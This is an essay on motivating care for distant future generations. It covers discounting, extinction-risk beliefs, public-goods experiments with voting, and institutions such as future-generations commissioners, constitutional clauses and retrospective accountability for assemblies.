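Some harms threaten nobody now alive. If spending $10 billion today would save a million people from drowning in 2300 and nobody before then, each life saved would cost $10,000, a tiny fraction of what the government will pay to prevent a death on the roads. If only people alive today count, the benefit is zero. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis does count later people, but at a 3% discount rate a life worth $11.8 million now is worth about $3,600 in 2300. The million lives are then worth $3.6 billion, which is less than the project costs. With the 7% rate and the $7 million figure, each life is worth about six cents.

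Cutting emissions would also protect people alive today from heat and storms, so pointing to these dangers can support some of the cuts that would reduce sea-level rise by 2300. It can't support further cuts that would burden people alive today more than they would benefit them.

### Can a warning weaken the will to prevent disaster?

In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe the risk of extinction is high have less incentive to prevent it, because a benefit is worth less to people who may not be there to enjoy it.

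In their model, each person has a chance m of dying in any year, and humanity has a chance M of dying out. A selfish person therefore gives next year's welfare a weight of

(1 − M) × (1 − m)

Someone who cares about a whole family line also counts the new members, who arrive at a birth rate b:

(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and only 1 − M remains. Children can make up for their parents' deaths but not for extinction. If people's estimate of M rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight the family gives to a benefit 50 years away falls from 0.95 to 0.61. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who think extinction is more likely will invest less in long-term projects, including those that would reduce the risk.

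They assume that the risk is the same every year, and that people act on what they believe the risk is, whatever the true risk. They make an exception for people who are convinced that a particular measure will lower the risk, who may approve it and become more patient again. This is a large exception, because few people would pay for prevention they didn't expect to work.

Growiec and Prettner also assume that people have no other reason to discount, and this matters more than they suggest. Adding up the weights on all future years gives the value of the whole future, measured in years of present welfare. The table shows how much that value rises if a measure permanently halves the yearly risk. Its last column adds a discount rate of 5% a year, which is typical of models of the whole economy.

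| Believed yearly risk of extinction | Gain with no other discounting | Gain with 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.2 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 1.6 years |

With no other discounting, the paradox holds, since people who believe in the higher risk gain only a tenth as much from halving it as people who believe in the lower one. If they have ordinary impatience, they gain about eight times as much, because they care mostly about the next few decades, when a higher risk means there is more danger to remove. A warning makes prevention more attractive to them. The little evidence from real audiences is consistent with this. Of the people Kestin and Soares surveyed after the Harvard talk, 96% said that reducing the risk from AI should be a global priority, though saying so required no sacrifice.

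The paradox does more to weaken the case for projects that don't reduce the risk of extinction, such as limiting sea-level rise. Raising the estimated yearly risk from the Stern Review's 0.1% to 1% cuts the chance that anyone will be alive in 2300 from about 76% to about 6%. A campaigner who convinces people of the higher figure also gives them a sound reason to worry less about sea levels in 2300.

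## Can institutions make up for weak motivation?

Institutions can make up for weak motivation as long as most people have some motivation. In experiments, most members of a group try to preserve a resource that their successors need, but the group usually uses it up anyway. A binding vote often solves this problem. Outside the laboratory, later governments can abolish an institution, and several have.

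### Tying one's own hands

Self-binding means limiting one's later choices, by a contract, law or constitution, to keep to a long-term aim. In the classic example, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Birnbacher mentions gambling addicts who have demanded a legal right to make casinos turn them away.

Self-binding makes sense for anyone who expects to give in to the urge to delay. Ruth, who kept putting off insulating her loft, valued doing the job tomorrow at +1.5 units. She would therefore gain by paying less than 1.5 units now for a contract that forced her to do it then.

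Birnbacher distinguishes internal from external self-binding. Internal self-binding uses conscience to hold a person to a rule. Someone who has made care for the future part of who they are will feel guilty about breaking the rule, which gives them a motive to keep it even when the rule itself doesn't move them. But people can't choose their consciences at will, and guilt often loses to temptation. Birnbacher therefore thinks individuals do better with external self-binding, in which they hand control to somebody else, such as the state.

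Handing control to the state also helps people who aren't impulsive. Under a law that applies to everyone, Ruth can be sure that others will contribute too and that nobody can take advantage of her idealism. The state can also give the work to people who enjoy it. Surveys repeatedly find that many citizens want to conserve nature but very few will volunteer to do it, so it makes sense for citizens to pay keen conservationists to do the work.

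A whole society can bind itself internally, through its schools, laws, constitution and courts, or externally, through treaties or bodies such as the European Central Bank, which national governments can't overrule. Birnbacher trusts constitutions more than ordinary laws because they are harder to change and bind later politicians.

Self-binding protects an aim someone already has. If Ruth doesn't care about the people of 2300, she has no reason to tie her hands for their sake. A promise that has to last until 2300 would also mostly bind people who never made it. The social theorist Jon Elster, who had popularised the comparison between self-binding and Ulysses tied to the mast, argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that the makers of a constitution often bind other people rather than themselves.

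### A shared pool and a greedy few

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game to study sacrifices for later groups. Five online participants form a generation and share a pool of 100 units. Each can take up to 20 units (worth $1 in total). If the group takes 50 units or fewer, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another will follow. An individual always earns the most by taking 20 units, since members gain nothing from what they leave behind and later groups can't reward or punish them.

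Most participants were generous anyway, with 68% taking no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group had refilled, and none was left for a fourth group. In most groups, a minority of participants had exhausted the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote. Each member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted. Selfish voters would have chosen 20 units each, so the vote worked only because most people weren't selfish.

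The voting rule matters so much because it lets the pool survive if three of the five members hold back, whereas without a vote all five must. Suppose each member is equally likely to hold back and take 10 units, and anyone who doesn't hold back takes 20. Without a vote, a single member taking 20 brings the total to 60, which exhausts the pool.

| Chance that each member holds back | Pool refills without a vote | Pool refills with a binding vote |
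|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

The real groups did a little better than 15% without a vote, because some members took less than their share and made up for those who took more. Voting also changed what people chose, and 88% of voters proposed 10 units or fewer. Hauser and colleagues think many people are conditional cooperators, who will make a sacrifice if they expect others to. A binding vote removes the risk of being the only one to make it.

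The vote has to bind everybody. In another version, three members were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. In long games simulated from participants' choices, only 1.5% of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote covered all five members. The researchers compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which committed only some countries to cuts.

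### Later versions of the game

Lohse and Waichman (2020) found the same collapse without a binding rule in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*. In their laboratory experiment, each member of a three-person group received €10, and the next group received its money only if the current one gave up at least €15 in total. Only 29% of the sequences of groups reached a second group, and none reached a fourth. Lohse and Waichman doubted that anyone could enforce a vote between countries, so they tested whether members could police each other by paying to reduce one another's earnings. With this option, 56% of the sequences reached a second group and 17% reached a fourth, which was still far less successful than the binding vote.

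Climate policy is also difficult because nobody knows exactly how much damage a natural system can take. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some groups that the pool would refill if they took no more than 40 units, and others only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. Among groups that inherited a full pool, those without a vote refilled it 17% of the time when they knew the limit and 23% when they didn't. Those with a vote refilled it 88% and 85% of the time, respectively. Each version started with only ten pools, so the study could have missed a modest effect of uncertainty.

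Balmford and colleagues also separated the effect of the median rule itself from the effect of voting on people's choices. In simulations with a known limit, groups without a vote refilled the pool 19% of the time. Applying the median rule afterwards to the same choices raised this to 33%, while groups that really voted did so 90% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from people choosing differently once they knew the result would bind everyone. When the limit was uncertain, the rule by itself accounted for more of the gain, raising the figure from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% for real voting.

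People who decide alone do much better than people who decide in groups, as we would expect if distrust is the main obstacle. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, had 137 people each decide for a whole generation and 123 others decide in groups of three. About 98% of the lone deciders held back in the first generation, against 70% of the group members. Bayle and colleagues conclude that the resource runs out mainly because people expect their contemporaries to be greedy, not because they are indifferent to later generations.

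That conclusion probably doesn't extend to people living in 2300. The "future generations" in these games are other participants in the same study, and holding back cost about 50 cents in the original version. A group in which nearly everyone would give up 50 cents for a later player may still refuse to pay a fuel tax for someone born in 2270.

### When the generous are a minority

*Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020) reports much worse results from 144 Japanese students. Groups of three chose by majority vote whether to share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Each time a group took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for every later group. Five groups in a row that took the larger sum would earn 9,000 yen in total, while five that took the smaller sum would earn 13,500. In simulations based on the students' votes, groups chose the smaller sum only 9%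 of the time.

The two results are compatible, because a majority vote gives the whole group whatever most of its members want. Only a third of the students in the first generation voted for the smaller sum, and the top row of the table shows how badly a vote works when so few people are generous. The students may have been less generous because greed did less harm in their game. A greedy group left its successors about three-quarters of what they could have had, whereas in Hauser and colleagues' game it left them nothing.

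The researchers also tried giving people extra votes to cast on behalf of later groups. Groups held back 15% of the time when one member had such a vote and 17% of the time when all three did. Many participants used both votes for the larger sum. In an earlier experiment, people with one vote often switched to the selfish option when somebody else had an extra vote for the future, perhaps because they felt that person was now responsible for it.

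### Speaking for people who aren't there

Talking seems to work better than extra votes. In an earlier version of the same game, by Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three discussed the choice face to face for ten minutes and held back 28% of the time. When the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups, the figure rose to 60%. One person can't outvote two, so the representative must have persuaded at least one of the others. The role of representing the future is harder to ignore when it requires arguing aloud than when it only requires casting a vote.

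This experiment comes from Future Design, a Japanese research programme that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped found. *Futurability, Survivability, and the Non‐Steady State in the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma* (Saijo, 2024) starts from the premise that democracy, markets and science all fail to properly account for later consequences, so societies have to design mechanisms to correct all three.

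The best-known field case is Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan. In 2015 the town asked groups of residents to draw up plans for 2060. Some groups planned as themselves, and others imagined living in the town in 2060. The first groups focused on current problems and services, while the imagined future residents were more willing to choose difficult projects with distant benefits. Residents also accepted a rise of about 6% in water charges to pay for renewing the water supply.

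Yahaba shows that ordinary people can take on the role and that a town hall can use it. It is weaker evidence that the role makes people sacrifice much, because a new water main benefits the people who pay for it and many residents' children will still be alive in 2060. The residents also knew which point of view the organisers wanted them to take.

### Offices and laws for future generations

Some governments have appointed a permanent official to represent future generations. In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. The commissioner could demand information from ministries and give an opinion on bills in a dozen policy areas. The office gained influence because the commissioner was entitled to time to prepare an opinion, and so could in practice delay legislation. But members of the Knesset complained of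 interference and cost. When Shoham's term ended in 2006 they appointed no successor, and a few years later they repealed the law that created the commission.

Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. Fülöp could investigate complaints from the public, obtain documents, call on polluters to stop and intervene in court cases. His office received many complaints about local building and pollution. In 2010 a new government won a two-thirds majority and later replaced the constitution. From 2012 it merged the country's separate ombudsmen into a single office, in which the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy with fewer staff and little power to act alone.

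Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. The Act sets seven national goals and obliges public bodies to plan for the long term. A commissioner advises these bodies and can review their work. They have to publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner can't veto anything. The commissioner's best-known success came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway around Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The First Minister gave cost and environmental damage as the reasons, so the motorway might have been cancelled without the Act. In the same year a High Court judge rejected an attempt to use the Act against a school closure, ruling that its duties were too general. The office has lasted, and a second commissioner took over in 2023.

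The political scientist Michael Rose has compared bodies of this kind in several countries. According to the summary of the findings in *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* (Tasaki and Kameyama, 2024), these bodies can usually voice the interests of future generations, but many can't act as real watchdogs, and governments can ignore them.

The philosopher Tyler John, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, adds that governments often abolish such bodies for having too much formal power. Together, the two findings suggest a choice between an office that politicians ignore and one that they abolish. Israel and Wales fit this pattern. Hungary fits it less well, since its government was weakening many checks on its power and was not specifically opposed to protecting future generations.

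Institutions without formal powers can be closed too. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on the long-term effects of technology, had no formal powers, yet Congress closed it in 1995. In a 1990 study that John cites, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful, and according to another analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

### A bonus from the next generation

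John's own proposal is meant to give officials a reason to care about people who can't vote for them. It builds on citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot study a question with help from experts and advise the government. Ireland's 2016 assembly prompted the referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion, so a body that can only advise may still have a large effect. John would set up a permanent assembly to represent future generations.

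He would then add retrospective accountability, which means rewarding decision-makers years later according to how well their decisions turned out. About thirty years after an assembly sits, a later assembly would judge the earlier one's work and set its members' pension bonuses accordingly.

By itself, this would make members think thirty years ahead. To make them think further ahead, John has each assembly judge how well the previous one judged its own predecessor. Suppose an assembly sits in 2030. Its members want a bonus from the assembly of 2060, which wants a bonus from the assembly of 2090 and will therefore reward whatever it expects people in 2090 to approve of. The members of 2030 thus have a reason to care about 2090 and, by the same reasoning, about 2120 and so on, reaching 2300 after nine thirty-year steps.

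The chain works only if members expect that they will live long enough to collect their bonus and that the assembly will still exist. They also have to care several times more about their own bonus than about giving one to their predecessors. If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, its members will have no bonus to earn, and the scheme will depend on their being fair-minded. John prefers a chain with no known end. In another chapter, *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, he proposes assemblies of young people, who can expect to be alive when their work is judged.

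Even with all these conditions in place, the members of each assembly might agree to pay their predecessors in full, whatever they had done, and expect the same treatment in return. John accepts that this arrangement would also be stable, but he thinks it is unlikely because most officials try to follow their mandate and because the public would abolish a corrupt assembly, along with its bonuses. The second reason depends on voters noticing the corruption and objecting to it.

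The bonus may also motivate people less than the scheme requires. To someone who discounts by 3% a year, a bonus of $100,000 in thirty years is worth about $40,000 today. In an earlier talk, John noted some evidence that public servants care more about the work than about pay. If so, choosing the right people might matter more than paying them later. He also accepts that without small trials it is hard to know how well a chain of assemblies would work.

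### Who keeps the promise?

The main objection to all the institutions described here is that they can't replace moral concern if they need it to survive. Somebody has to care enough to create an institution, and somebody later has to care enough not to abolish it. Israel's commission lasted one term because the next Knesset didn't want it.

The strongest reason to think they can is that institutions need much less motivation than individuals acting alone. If protecting the coastlines of 2300 depended on private virtue, nearly everyone would have to make sacrifices every year. A law needs a majority on only one day, and it then binds everyone, including the reluctant. It can also be easier to pass if its burdens come later. A present-biased parliament that would reject emissions cuts starting today may accept cuts that start in five years. In surveys, large numbers of legal scholars and ordinary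 citizens say they want more legal protection for future people, so the majority may sometimes exist. Electoral pressure can keep politicians from acting on that support, but a scandal, a disaster or a new constitution occasionally gives them a chance.

A short-lived majority can bind later ones if it makes its decision hard to undo. In 1994 Germany added an article to its constitution that commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations. In 2021 the Constitutional Court relied partly on that article when it ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Within months parliament moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Most of the politicians of 1994 had retired by then, and the court could act without anyone first persuading their successors that future people matter.

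Hungary provides similar evidence. The government that demoted the ombudsman also wrote into the new constitution a duty to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court used that duty to strike down a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit. In that case, the clause had more effect than the weakened office could have had.

These successes still depended on living people. People born centuries from now could not have brought the German case. Its complainants included young people who would themselves have faced drastic restrictions after 2030, and the court based its ruling on their freedoms.

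Politicians can also change constitutional limits when enough of them agree. In 2006 Birnbacher praised another article of the German constitution, which kept government borrowing below the level of public investment. Parliament replaced it with a stricter limit in 2009, then loosened that limit in March 2025 to pay for defence and infrastructure. Governments can also withdraw from treaties, as Canada announced it would do from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011. Some binding rules don't help the future. Birnbacher points out that in many welfare states, legal rights to benefits make it harder to reduce the national debt.

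Even a strong rule is less likely to survive the longer it has to last. If a constitutional clause has a 90% chance of surviving any thirty-year period, its chance of lasting until 2300 is about 0.9^9, or 39%. If the chance per period is 80%, that falls to 13%. The founders can raise those odds by making repeal difficult, but people in 2100 and 2200 will also have to want to keep the clause.
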